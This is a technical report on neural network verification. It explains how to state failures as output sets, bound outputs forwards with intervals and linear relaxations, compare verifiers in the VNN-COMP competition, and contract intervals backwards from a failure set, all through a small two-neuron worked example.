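# Finding neural network failures by propagating constraints backwards from the output, compared with other verification methods

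## Stating a failure as a set of outputs

Neural network verification means proving how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set, including untested ones. Its methods work in two directions, which *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls forward and backward analysis. A forward method starts from a set of inputs and works out which outputs the network could produce. A backward method starts from a set of outputs, typically ones the network should never produce, and works out which inputs could lead to them.

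Backward constraint propagation starts from a condition on the network's output that describes the failure. It deduces what this condition implies for the last layer, then for the layer before it, and so on back to the inputs. If the resulting conditions contradict one another, no input can cause the failure. Otherwise, they leave a region to search for such an input. Before the analysis can start, someone has to state the failure in a form that a machine can calculate with.

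### The network and the worked example

A neural network computes a function from one list of numbers (pixels, sensor readings) to another (a score for each label, a steering command). In a feed-forward network, the calculation passes through a sequence of layers without looping back. Each layer computes z = Wa + b, where a is the vector of values from the previous layer, W is a matrix of constants called weights, and b is a vector of constants called biases. The layer then applies a nonlinear function, called the activation, to each entry of z. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of z, together with its activation, is called a neuron. The final layer generally has no activation.

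Training sets a network's weights and biases from data. After training they are fixed, and the network is an ordinary but very long formula. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats it as a program without difficult loops, so techniques for proving things about software also apply to it. With ReLU activations, the formula becomes linear once we know which neurons are on (positive) and which are off. Most of the difficulty in what follows comes from not knowing which are on.

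One small network will serve as the worked example throughout:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each between 0 and 1.

The network has two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, weights of 1 or −1, and no biases. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the same layer as the first hidden layer of their running example, but they add more layers after it and let the inputs range from −1 to 1. For the input (0.5, 0.25), the two neurons receive 0.75 and 0.25, and y = 1. For (0.25, 0.5), they receive 0.75 and −0.25, so the second neuron outputs 0 and y = 0.75.

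On the square [0,1]², the first neuron never switches off, because x1 + x2 cannot be negative there, and the second is on exactly when x1 exceeds x2. So y equals 2·x1 when x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 otherwise, or equivalently y = max(2·x1, x1 + x2). Neither expression can exceed 2 on the square, and the input (1, 1) gives 2, so the true maximum is 2. This calculation would be impossible by hand for a network with thousands of neurons, but here it gives us a known answer for checking each method.

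### From a requirement to a failure set

For a conventional program, the natural thing to prove is that it computes the function its author intended. Albarghouthi points out that this is hopeless for a network that recognises cats or translates English into Hindi, because nobody can define those tasks mathematically, which is why people train networks to do them. But one can often state particular things that the network must or must not do. Such a statement has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which limits the outputs. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure broadly, as any violation of the specification of desired behaviour. Here, a failure mode of a trained model is a set of inputs that satisfy the precondition and produce an undesired output.

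Albarghouthi gives an example from a much-studied network that advises an aircraft on avoiding others. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. If the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60, then the score for doing nothing should be below 1,500. To look for a failure, we keep the input conditions and reverse the output condition, so that the score for doing nothing is 1,500 or more.

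The conditions on the inputs give the *input domain*, the bounded set of inputs to check. The reversed condition gives the *failure set*, the outputs that count as failures. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) defines a verification query as these two sets together with the network. The query is satisfiable if there is a *counterexample*, an input in the domain whose output is in the failure set. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable and the original requirement holds.

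The reversal is a common source of confusion, since "unsatisfiable" sounds like bad news and is in fact the good outcome. It also falls to a person to carry it out. VNN-LIB, the standard text format for such queries, accepts only questions of the form "is there an input such that...", and so, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, whoever writes the specification must negate the requirement by hand. The annual competition for verification tools follows the same convention: Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a specification as the definition of a counterexample. In the notation of VNN-LIB's first version, the question whether the worked example can reach 1.8 takes three lines:

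```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (<= 1.8 Y0))
```

X0 and X1 stand for the inputs x1 and x2, and Y0 stands for the output y. This report uses two failure sets for the example. The network cannot reach the first, y ≥ 2.4, because its maximum output is 2. It can reach the second, y ≥ 1.8. A good method should rule out the first and find inputs for the second without being told the maximum.

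Papers in this literature nearly always state a failure set as linear inequalities on the network's output y. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) writes them as Hy + d ≤ 0, where each row of the matrix H, with its entry in d, gives one inequality, and all of them must hold. Constraints in this form stay linear when moved back through a linear layer. If the last layer computes y = Wz + b, substituting gives HWz + Hb + d ≤ 0, a set of linear inequalities on the previous layer's output z. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) instead attaches the inequalities to the network as an extra linear layer, and then only needs to check the signs of the new outputs.

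### Three failures written out

The first example is a classifier that reads handwritten digits and correctly labels an image as 7. The image has 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. Local robustness, a standard requirement, means that the label should not change when each pixel changes by at most 0.1. The input domain is then a 784-dimensional box centred on the image and cut off at 0 and 1. The network gives ten scores, y0 to y9, and the label is the digit with the highest score. The single inequality y1 − y7 ≥ 0 describes the failure in which the network mistakes the image for a 1, counting a tie as a failure.

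But the image could also be mistaken for a 3 or a 9. Robustness fails if any wrong digit's score reaches the right digit's score, so the full failure set is a union of nine sets, one for each wrong digit, rather than a single list of inequalities that must all hold. Kaulen and colleagues report that the competition's rules require robustness to be stated in this form, as an "or" over the other classes, and that specifications in general may combine "or" and "and" on both the inputs and the outputs. The inputs that lead into a union are the union of the inputs that lead into each piece, so an analyst can check the nine sets one at a time. Proving robustness requires all nine queries to be unsatisfiable, and an input that satisfies any one of them is a counterexample.

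The second case is a controller that must keep a system out of a forbidden state. Kotha and colleagues use a double integrator, a textbook model of an object pushed along a line, whose state is a position p and a velocity v. The network takes the state as input and outputs a push u, after which the position becomes p + v + 0.5u and the velocity becomes v + u. The forbidden region covers positions from 4.5 to 5.0 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, so a state is in it when four linear inequalities all hold.

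These inequalities apply to the next state, but the network returns only u. Kotha and colleagues therefore build the equations of motion into the network, so that the combined network maps the current state to the next one. The failing inputs are then the states from which the object enters the forbidden region one step later. To look further ahead, they chain copies of the combined network, and ten steps require 21 layers.

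The third failure is misplaced confidence, in which a classifier assigns an input unlike anything in its training data to a known class. One remedy is to train the classifier with an additional score for "none of these". Kotha and colleagues use two ordinary classes, scored y0 and y1, and an abstention score y2. The classifier assigns an input to a known class when max(y0, y1) ≥ y2, so the set of interest is the union of y0 ≥ y2 and y1 ≥ y2. They avoid splitting this union by rewriting the maximum as max(y0 − y1, 0) + y1 and adding one more ReLU layer to compute it, which leaves a single inequality on a slightly larger network.

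We cannot tell from the outputs alone whether this classifier has failed, because we want it to be confident near the training data. We have to either exclude familiar inputs from the input domain, or find all the inputs that produce confident outputs and check whether any are far from the data. The classifier also shows how much judgement goes into a specification. Albarghouthi argues that specifying is harder than verifying. Specifying is harder still for a language model, because there is no obvious way to describe its bad answers as inequalities on scores.

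### Images, preimages and approximations

The *image* of an input domain is the set of all outputs that the network gives on it. In the worked example, the image of the square is the interval from 0 to 2. The *preimage* of a failure set is the set of all inputs in the input domain whose outputs lie in the failure set. The preimage of y ≥ 2.4 is empty. Later sections show how to find the preimage of y ≥ 1.8, which is not empty.

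Networks are generally not reversible, so many inputs can produce the same output. In the example, (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.75) all give y = 1. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that exact preimages are infeasible to compute for large networks because the inputs must be divided into regions where the network is linear, and the number of on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In practice, methods therefore compute a simpler set and keep track of whether it includes extra inputs or leaves some out.

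An *outer approximation* (usually called an over-approximation in the literature) contains the whole preimage, so every input outside it provably does not fail. If it is empty, there are no failures. If it is not empty, some or all of the inputs inside it may still be harmless. An *inner approximation* (usually called an under-approximation) lies wholly within the preimage, so every input in it provably fails, though other inputs outside it may fail too. We need to know which kind of region a method returns to draw either conclusion.

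A verification method is *sound* if every property it reports holds for the mathematical model it analyses. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns a correct yes or no. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness can take an impractical amount of computing time.

The definition of soundness refers to a mathematical model of the network, which may differ from the network as a computer runs it. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) observe in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verification tools often treat a network as a function of real numbers, whereas computers run it in finite-precision arithmetic. They also note that the first version of VNN-LIB gave users no way to specify which they meant. The second version has users declare the number type.

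### Whether, where and how much

Given a network and a failure set, we can ask whether any failing input exists, where the failing inputs are, or how many there are. A method that answers one of these questions well may be useless for another.

The classical verification problem is to decide whether any input in the domain produces an output in the failure set. The answer is yes whether a single point or half the input domain is unsafe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) criticizes the binary answer for this reason and poses the problem of listing all the safe regions, or by the same means all the unsafe ones. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) instead poses the problem of counting the unsafe inputs.

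Inputs can be counted only if there are finitely many of them. On a continuous domain, the equivalent is volume, so Zhang and colleagues ask whether the preimage of a chosen output set fills at least a proportion p of the input domain. The chosen outputs can be desirable ones. In their example, a network assigns positions on a square to one of four parking lots, and it must choose the first lot on at least 90% of that lot's area.

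A complete map of the preimage would answer all three questions, but the preimage's volume alone does not answer the first. Suppose that only outputs of 2 or more counted as failures in the worked example. The failing inputs would be the edge of the square where x1 = 1. An edge has no area, so the failing proportion would be zero even though there would be infinitely many counterexamples.

### Three meanings of "backward"

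Three procedures in this field work from a network's output towards its input, and all of them are called "backward". The only one discussed here is deduction from an output constraint.

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each weight or input changes. In the worked example, the gradient at the input (0.5, 0.25) is (2, 0), so y rises twice as fast as x1 and does not change with x2. This describes the network only at that input and immediately around it. It can suggest where to search for a failure, but it does not rule out any inputs.

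To bound the output, back-substitution writes it as an expression in the last hidden layer, replaces each neuron there with a linear bound in terms of the previous layer, and continues until only the inputs remain. Zhang and colleagues refer to this as the "backward mode" of linear bounding. The substitution moves backwards through the network, but it produces a forward result, a bound on the output over the whole input domain. In its ordinary form, the procedure doesn't use the failure set, so it gives the same bound on y whether the failure threshold is 1.8 or 2.4.

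To reason from an output constraint, we assume that the failure has happened and work out what must then have been true earlier in the network. Kotha and colleagues give a one-input example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), where x lies between −2 and 2 and the outputs of interest lie between 1 and 1.02. The output condition alone implies that x is at most 1.02, because neither ReLU can be negative and so neither can exceed 1.02.

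We can now use both ends of the network together. If x were negative, the first ReLU would be zero and the second less than 1, so y could not reach 1. So x is at least 0, both neurons are on, and y = 2x + 1. For y to be at most 1.02, x can be at most 0.01. This shrinks the range of possible inputs from a width of 3.02 (−2 to 1.02) to 0.01, and removes only values that could not have produced the output in question.

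## Bounding the outputs forwards

Most verifiers, including many that later reason backwards from the failure, start with the input domain. They compute limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer, until they have limits on the output. Albarghouthi describes this *forward bounding* as running the network on an infinite set of inputs instead of a single one. If the output limits rule out the failure set, no input in the domain can fail and the analysis is finished. In the worked example with the failure set y ≥ 2.4, any upper limit on y below 2.4 would prove that no failure is possible.

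### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower limit l and an upper limit u. To carry them through a layer z = Wa + b, we need the largest and smallest values that each entry of z could take. A positive weight contributes most when its input is at the upper limit, and a negative weight contributes most when its input is at the lower limit. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix W with its positive entries set to zero. Then:

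upper limit of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

lower limit of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so we bound its output by applying it to both ends of the input interval, which turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the worked example, the first neuron receives x1 + x2, which lies in [0, 2]. The second receives x1 − x2, which lies in [−1, 1], with its minimum at x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and its maximum at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. After the ReLUs, the two ranges are [0, 2] and [0, 1]. Adding them gives a range of [0, 3] for y, which does not exclude 2.4.

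Each of these ranges is exact for its own neuron, but the two maxima can't occur together, because the first neuron outputs 2 only when x2 = 1 and the second outputs 1 only when x2 = 0. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the neurons share their inputs, so it adds the two maxima anyway. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, call this the dependency problem and give a simple example, in which subtracting the interval [l, u] from itself yields [l − u, u − l], although any number minus itself is zero. The problem is worst in deep networks, because every layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

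### Straight lines in place of the ReLU

The usual remedy is to bound each neuron with expressions instead of numbers. *Symbolic intervals* enclose each neuron's value between two linear expressions in the inputs, so that x2 in one neuron can cancel x2 in another. Affine layers lose no precision, since a linear combination of linear expressions is again linear. A *stable* ReLU, whose input keeps one sign over the whole domain, also loses none because it either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero.

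The loss comes from *unstable* neurons, whose input z can be negative or positive (l < 0 < u). The ReLU then has a bend at zero, and no single linear expression describes it. A *linear relaxation* replaces it by straight lines on either side:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. Together with the lower lines for α = 0 and α = 1, it encloses a triangle, so this is called the triangle relaxation. Two well-known methods, CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), use this upper line and choose a lower line for each neuron. According to Kern and colleagues, the lower line is 0 when u is smaller than |l| and z otherwise, which keeps the area between the lines small. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the α values that give the best final bound.

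In the worked example the first neuron is stable, so ReLU(z1) = z1. The second has l = −1 and u = 1, so its upper line is 0.5(z2 + 1). Back-substitution starts at the output and works towards the inputs:

1. y is the sum of the two hidden outputs. Their ranges, [0, 2] and [0, 1], give y ≤ 3.
2. Replacing the ReLUs gives y ≤ z1 + 0.5(z2 + 1). The ranges of z1 and z2 again give y ≤ 3.
3. Replacing z1 and z2 gives y ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2 + 1) = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5. On the square this is at most 2.5.

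A further step can improve the answer even though replacing a ReLU by a line can only loosen the expression. Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, explain this as a trade-off, because we then evaluate the looser expression over an earlier layer, whose ranges lose less information. Here half of the x2 from the first neuron cancels against the x2 term from the second. For the lower bound we use αz2 instead, which gives y ≥ (1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2. This is never below 0 on the square, so every choice of α gives the true minimum.

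A verifier can also propagate symbolic expressions forwards, from the inputs to the output, in a single pass. This takes less computation than back-substitution but can give looser bounds. Suppose two later neurons hold a + 1 and a, where a = ReLU(z2), and the output is their difference, which is always 1. A forward pass replaces a with its bounds in both neurons before taking the difference. It then subtracts a lower line for a from the upper line for a + 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 when α = 0. Back-substitution takes the difference before replacing a, so a cancels and the upper bound is 1.

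This accuracy requires a lot of computation. The number of back-substitution passes grows with the square of the number of layers, because every unstable neuron needs its own bounds before the method can draw its lines. Kern and colleagues compromise between accuracy and computation by introducing new variables for some unstable neurons during a forward pass. In the example above, a would be a variable and would still cancel. However, each new variable stands in for earlier variables, which can then no longer cancel. Zonotopes, another common representation, also allow cancellation by attaching a shared error term to each relaxed neuron. In our example, ReLU(z2) would become 0.5·z2 + 0.25 + 0.25e, with e between −1 and 1, which amounts to using parallel upper and lower lines.

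The method also takes less computation if it skips work that cannot change the result. In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025), Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues checked during each back-substitution whether the neuron had already been shown to be stable, and stopped if it had. The bounds stay the same. On vision networks with 92,000 to 21.8 million parameters, they found little or no gain for the small networks and up to 40% for the large ones.

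### Why the bound stays above the true maximum

The expression 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 reaches 2.5 at the input (1, 1). There z2 = 0, so the second ReLU outputs 0 while the upper line is at 0.5. This gap of 0.5 accounts for all of the error. In general, the upper line is −lu/(u − l) above the ReLU at z = 0, so neurons whose ranges extend far on both sides of zero add the most error.

Relaxing several neurons together can add further error. Zelazny and colleagues analyse the same pair of neurons with both inputs between −1 and 1. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 4 and back-substitution gives 3, while the true maximum is 2. Each upper line touches its ReLU at both ends of that neuron's input range, but no input puts both neurons at an end at once, so the combined bound never touches the true function. The smallest gap between them is 1. They propose computing this gap with an optimisation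 solver and subtracting it from the bound, which here gives exactly 2. The same correction would not tighten the bound in our example on [0,1]², which already touches y at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### What an inconclusive bound means

We know that y never exceeds 2, but neither the bound of 3 nor the bound of 2.5 is low enough to exclude y ≥ 2.4. The bound of 2.5 is sound, so it proves that no output lies above 2.5. It doesn't prove whether any output lies between 2.4 and 2.5, so it is not evidence of a failure. It is also inconclusive for y ≥ 1.8, where failures do exist.

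A sensible next step is to run the network on the input where the bound is highest. In our example this is (1, 1), where the network outputs 2. That is a counterexample for the failure set y ≥ 1.8, but for y ≥ 2.4 it is a false alarm, which shows only that this one input is harmless. Some verifiers try the centre of the input domain instead, but the output at (0.5, 0.5) is 1, which is not a counterexample for either failure set. Kern and colleagues therefore use the symbolic bounds to pick better candidates.

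For a classifier, Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that an image is robust if the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bounds on all the others. Comparing separate ranges in this way can bring back the dependency problem at the last step. Subtracting another label's score from the correct label's and back-substituting the difference as one linear expression gives a tighter bound. If the lower bound on that difference is still negative, the result is inconclusive and the verifier needs another method.

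### Branch and bound

When the bounds leave a problem undecided, the verifier usually uses *branch and bound*. It splits the problem into smaller cases, bounds each of them again, drops those that the new bounds settle, and splits the rest. It stops when every case is proved, when some case yields a counterexample, or when time runs out. If time runs out, the cases already proved remain proved, but the original question is still open.

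One way to split is to cut the input domain. In the worked example, we can halve the square at x1 = 0.5. On the left half, z2 lies in [−1, 0.5], and the linear relaxation gives y ≤ 5/3 (about 1.67). On the right half, z2 lies in [−0.5, 1], and the relaxation gives y ≤ 7/3 (about 2.33). Both bounds are below 2.4, so this single cut proves that the network never reaches the first failure set.

With plain intervals, the same cut does not lower the upper bound of 3. However finely we slice x1, the slice that contains x1 = 1 keeps that bound, because the conflict is over x2. Cutting x2 into halves lowers the bound to 2.5, and cutting it into quarters lowers it to 2.25. This is why so much effort in verification goes into choosing where to split, and why a better bound and a better split can substitute for each other.

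The other way is to split on the state of an unstable ReLU. In our example only the second neuron is unstable, so there are two cases: y = 2·x1 when z2 ≥ 0, and y = x1 + x2 when z2 ≤ 0. These are the same two linear pieces as before, and y is at most 2 in each.

No relaxation remains in either case, and the bound of 2 is exact. It rules out an output of 2.4. It does not rule out a failure at the threshold of 1.8 in either case, and we find one by running the network at (1, 1).

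Splitting the inputs never quite achieves this. A square of width w in the corner at (1, 1) has a bound of 2 + w/2, so checking a threshold just above 2 would require very small pieces. Kern and colleagues' solver splits only on inputs, and they note that it is not complete. Splitting on ReLU states can be complete, because n unstable neurons have at most 2ⁿ combinations of states and the network is linear in each. The verifier must then apply each combination's conditions, such as z2 ≥ 0, when it checks for a failing input.

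But 2ⁿ is very large for any network of practical size, and the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Good bounds help by closing cases early and by showing that many neurons are stable and need no split. Whether it is faster to split on inputs or on neurons depends on the problem. Halving each pixel's range just once in a 784-pixel image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, whereas splitting on inputs can be manageable for a controller with five inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits on inputs for small problems and on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

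### Where forward verifiers stand

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the best public comparison. In 2025, its regular track had eight teams and 16 benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The benchmarks contain 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

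The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. It combines the linear bounds described above with branch and bound, runs both on graphics processors, and uses the conditions from each ReLU split to tighten the bounds. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances (92%). Its two-person team had the coding assistant Claude Code write the tool over two months. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

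One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately simple baseline. It first attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds on the whole input domain. If the bounds are inconclusive, it stops rather than splitting the problem. It solved 1,551 instances (46%), but its attack found counterexamples for 1,007 of these, and the bounds proved only 544 properties. The table shows how many instances the winner and SuperSimple solved on six benchmarks.

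| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 35 |
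| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The safeNLP instances somewhat inflate the overall percentages. They make up nearly a third of the total, and their networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier analyses only the small classifier that follows. Without safeNLP, the winner's share falls to 91% and PyRAT's to 71%.

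The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every instance on the largest network, where some specifications allow only one pixel to change, but little more than 60% of those on transformers a thousand times smaller. It also solved 38 of 60 instances on six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be provably robust. The organisers chose these 60 instances to include many hard ones. They drew them from a larger set of 60,000, of which α,β-CROWN had failed to finish 5% within the limit of 1,000 seconds per instance.

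A high count of proofs also needs checking. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than the winner, and no other tool produced a counterexample. These proofs may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence that they are. The benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack succeeds, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

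The same kind of filtering lowers SuperSimple's scores on the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, whose designers discarded instances that plain CROWN-style bounds could already prove. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. ACAS Xu is a fairer test of what unsplit forward bounds can do, because it keeps its ten original properties. Checking them in 2017 took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of just under two minutes per instance. SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 instances in which the property holds, and the other 85 needed more than one pass of forward bounds.

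## Contracting intervals backwards from the failure

Interval constraint propagation uses the failure set from the start to remove neuron and input values that conflict with the supposed failure, whereas a forward verifier uses the set only at the end, to check whether the output range overlaps it. Constraint propagation needs only interval arithmetic, run forwards and backwards through the network. In the worked example, this rules out an output of 2.4, which neither forward intervals nor linear bounds could do without splitting the square.

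### What a contractor may remove

The basic operation comes from the branch of numerical mathematics that solves equations and inequalities with intervals. A *box* gives one interval for each variable, and a *contractor* is a procedure that takes a box and returns another. Aldughaim, Alshmrany and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Symbolic Bounded Model Checking of Software Using Interval Methods via Contractors*, define it by two conditions. If S is the set of solutions, X is the old box and C(X) is the new one, then:

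C(X) ⊆ X

C(X) ∩ S = X ∩ S

The first condition ensures that the box never grows, and the second ensures that it never loses a solution. Here, the solutions are the failing inputs together with the neuron values they produce. The resulting input box is therefore an outer approximation of the preimage.

A procedure that returns every box unchanged meets both conditions, so a contractor is not necessarily useful. The best contractor returns the smallest box that contains all the solutions, but that box can also contain many points that are not solutions. In the worked example, the failing inputs for y ≥ 1.8 fill 10.5% of the square. The smallest box around them has x1 between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and it fills 20%.

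Two contractors applied one after the other make another contractor, since neither loses a solution. We can therefore build a contractor for a whole network from small ones that each handle a single equation. Aldughaim and colleagues build contractors this way for ordinary software. In one example, a program reads two non-negative whole numbers x and y, with x at most 20, and the condition x ≥ y shrinks the range of y from every value the machine can store to [0, 20]. They report that, over 7,044 verification tasks, contracting the variables' ranges first saved up to 75% of the memory and let their tool verify 1% more tasks.

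### Going back through a layer

A network layer has two operations, so we need a contractor for each. Take the affine operation first. A neuron receives z = w1·a1 + … + wn·an + b, and we know that z must lie between l and u. To learn something about one input ak, we isolate its term. That term is smallest when z is at its lower limit and the other terms are as large as their intervals allow, and largest in the opposite case:

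wk·ak ≥ l − b − (largest total of the other terms)

wk·ak ≤ u − b − (smallest total of the other terms)

Dividing by the weight wk gives an interval for ak, with the two limits swapped if the weight is negative. We keep only the part that overlaps the old interval. If ak feeds several neurons in the layer, we apply the rule for each neuron in turn. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses the same rule for networks with polynomial activations.

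We can predict how much this rule will remove using the *slack* s, the gap between the largest value of z that the current intervals allow and the smallest value that the failure allows. For a positive weight wk, the rule sets the new lower limit of ak to its upper limit minus s/wk, so it removes something only if s is less than wk times the width of ak's interval. If a neuron has 100 inputs with equal weights and equal ranges, the failure must confine z to the top 1% of its range before the rule removes anything. The method is therefore less effective in wide layers, because each input contributes only a small part of the sum.

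Next comes the activation. Suppose that a ReLU's output must lie between p and q.

- If p is positive, the neuron is on, and its input lies between p and q as well.
- If the range includes 0, the input is at most q but has no lower limit, because the ReLU turns every negative number into 0.
- If q is negative, no input works and the failure is impossible.

The sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), was a common activation before the ReLU. It is easier to invert because it rises from 0 to 1 without ever being flat. Applying the inverse function to both ends of the output range [p, q] gives the input range [ln(p/(1 − p)), ln(q/(1 − q))]. If p is 0, the input has no lower limit, and if q is 1, it has no upper limit.

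The missing lower limit is a problem for ReLU networks. Forets and Schilling (2023) point out in *The inverse problem for neural networks* that the preimage of an output set is generally unbounded, which makes an interval around it useless. For one experiment, they gave every layer the same number of neurons and replaced the ReLUs with leaky ReLUs, which multiply a negative number by a small constant instead of replacing it with zero. Interval inversion then ran about 100 times as fast as their exact computation of the preimage, but returned a coarser region.

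When the input domain is bounded, a forward pass supplies the neuron's missing lower limit, and the backward pass leaves that limit unchanged.

The whole procedure alternates between the two directions:

1. Compute the range of every neuron from the inputs forwards, and intersect each with the range it already has.
2. Intersect the output range with the failure set.
3. Apply the inverse rules from the last layer back to the inputs.
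4. Repeat until some range is empty or nothing changes.

Because the intervals can only shrink or stay the same, they must converge. They may converge only in the limit, so a program also needs a rule for stopping when the changes become negligible.

### Ruling out an output of 2.4

Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 be the inputs to the two neurons, and let a1 and a2 be their outputs. As before, the forward pass gives a1 in [0, 2], a2 in [0, 1] and y in [0, 3]. Now suppose y is at least 2.4.

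1. Since a2 is at most 1, a1 must be at least 1.4. Since a1 is at most 2, a2 must be at least 0.4.
2. Both of these limits are positive, so both neurons are on, with z1 ≥ 1.4 and z2 ≥ 0.4.
3. From x1 + x2 ≥ 1.4 and x1 ≤ 1, we get x2 ≥ 0.4.
4. From x1 − x2 ≥ 0.4, we get x1 ≥ 0.8 (because x2 is at least 0.4) and x2 ≤ 0.6 (because x1 is at most 1).

The input intervals have shrunk to x1 in [0.8, 1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6], a box covering 4% of the square. A forward pass from this box gives z1 ≤ 1.6 and z2 ≤ 0.6, so y ≤ 2.2. But we assumed y ≥ 2.4, so no inputs remain and the network cannot reach the failure set.

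The bound of 2.2 applies only to the inputs that remain after assuming the failure occurs. For the whole square, the argument proves only that y stays below 2.4.

Plain intervals work here because the backward pass turns the conditions on both neurons into incompatible limits on x2. A forward pass misses this conflict when it adds the two neurons' ranges.

The proof takes more rounds when the threshold is closer to the true maximum of 2. At a threshold of 2.1, the first backward pass leaves x2 in [0.1, 0.9]. Each round after that removes another 0.1 from each end, and after five rounds the forward pass gives y ≤ 2. At 2.01, each round removes only 0.01 from each end, so the proof takes 50 rounds. The procedure eventually rules out any threshold above 2, but the number of rounds grows without limit as the threshold approaches 2. Splitting on the state of the second neuron, as in branch and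 bound, gives the exact maximum at once.

### The same rules at a threshold of 1.8

Suppose that y is at least 1.8. Since a2 is at most 1, a1 must be at least 0.8. Since a1 is at most 2, a2 must be at least −0.2, which we already knew. The range of a2 still includes 0, so inverting the ReLU gives no lower limit for z2, which stays in [−1, 1]. The remaining constraint, x1 + x2 ≥ 0.8, implies that each input is at least −0.2, which we also knew already.

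The input box is still the full square because the slack, 1.2, is more than the width of either input's range. Another round would produce the same numbers. The best possible contractor would have removed 80% of the square, 89.5% of which contains no failures.

As with any outer approximation, an empty box proves that no input in the starting box fails, but a non-empty box may or may not contain failures. The full square at a threshold of 1.8 does contain some. For an example of a non-empty box that contains none, suppose there are three inputs between 0 and 1, and a failure requires x1 + x2 + x3 to be at least 1.6 at one neuron and at most 1.4 at another. No values of the inputs satisfy both conditions. But the first condition implies only that each input is at least −0.4, and the second only that each is at most 1.4, so neither shrinks the box.

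Splitting the square lets the method make progress again. If we cut it at x1 = 0.5, the left half has a1 ≤ 1.5 and a2 ≤ 0.5. An output of 1.8 would need a1 ≥ 1.3 and a2 ≥ 0.3. One neuron then requires x2 ≥ 0.8 and the other requires x2 ≤ 0.2, which is a contradiction, so the left half contains no failures. Forward intervals alone could not rule out a failure there, because they give an upper bound of 2, but the linear relaxation could, with a bound of about 1.67. The rules again remove nothing from the right half.

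Contraction can also prove that inputs do fail, if we run it on the harmless outputs instead. Aldughaim and colleagues call this reversed version an inner contractor and use it to remove the part of a program's search space where the required property certainly holds. Consider the box with x1 in [0.95, 1] and x2 in [0, 0.5], and suppose y is at most 1.8. Successive rounds shrink x2 to [0.1, 0.4], then [0.2, 0.3], then nothing. So every input in this box gives an output above 1.8, and the box is an inner approximation of the preimage. On the full square, the reversed version removes nothing either.

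### Validity interval analysis

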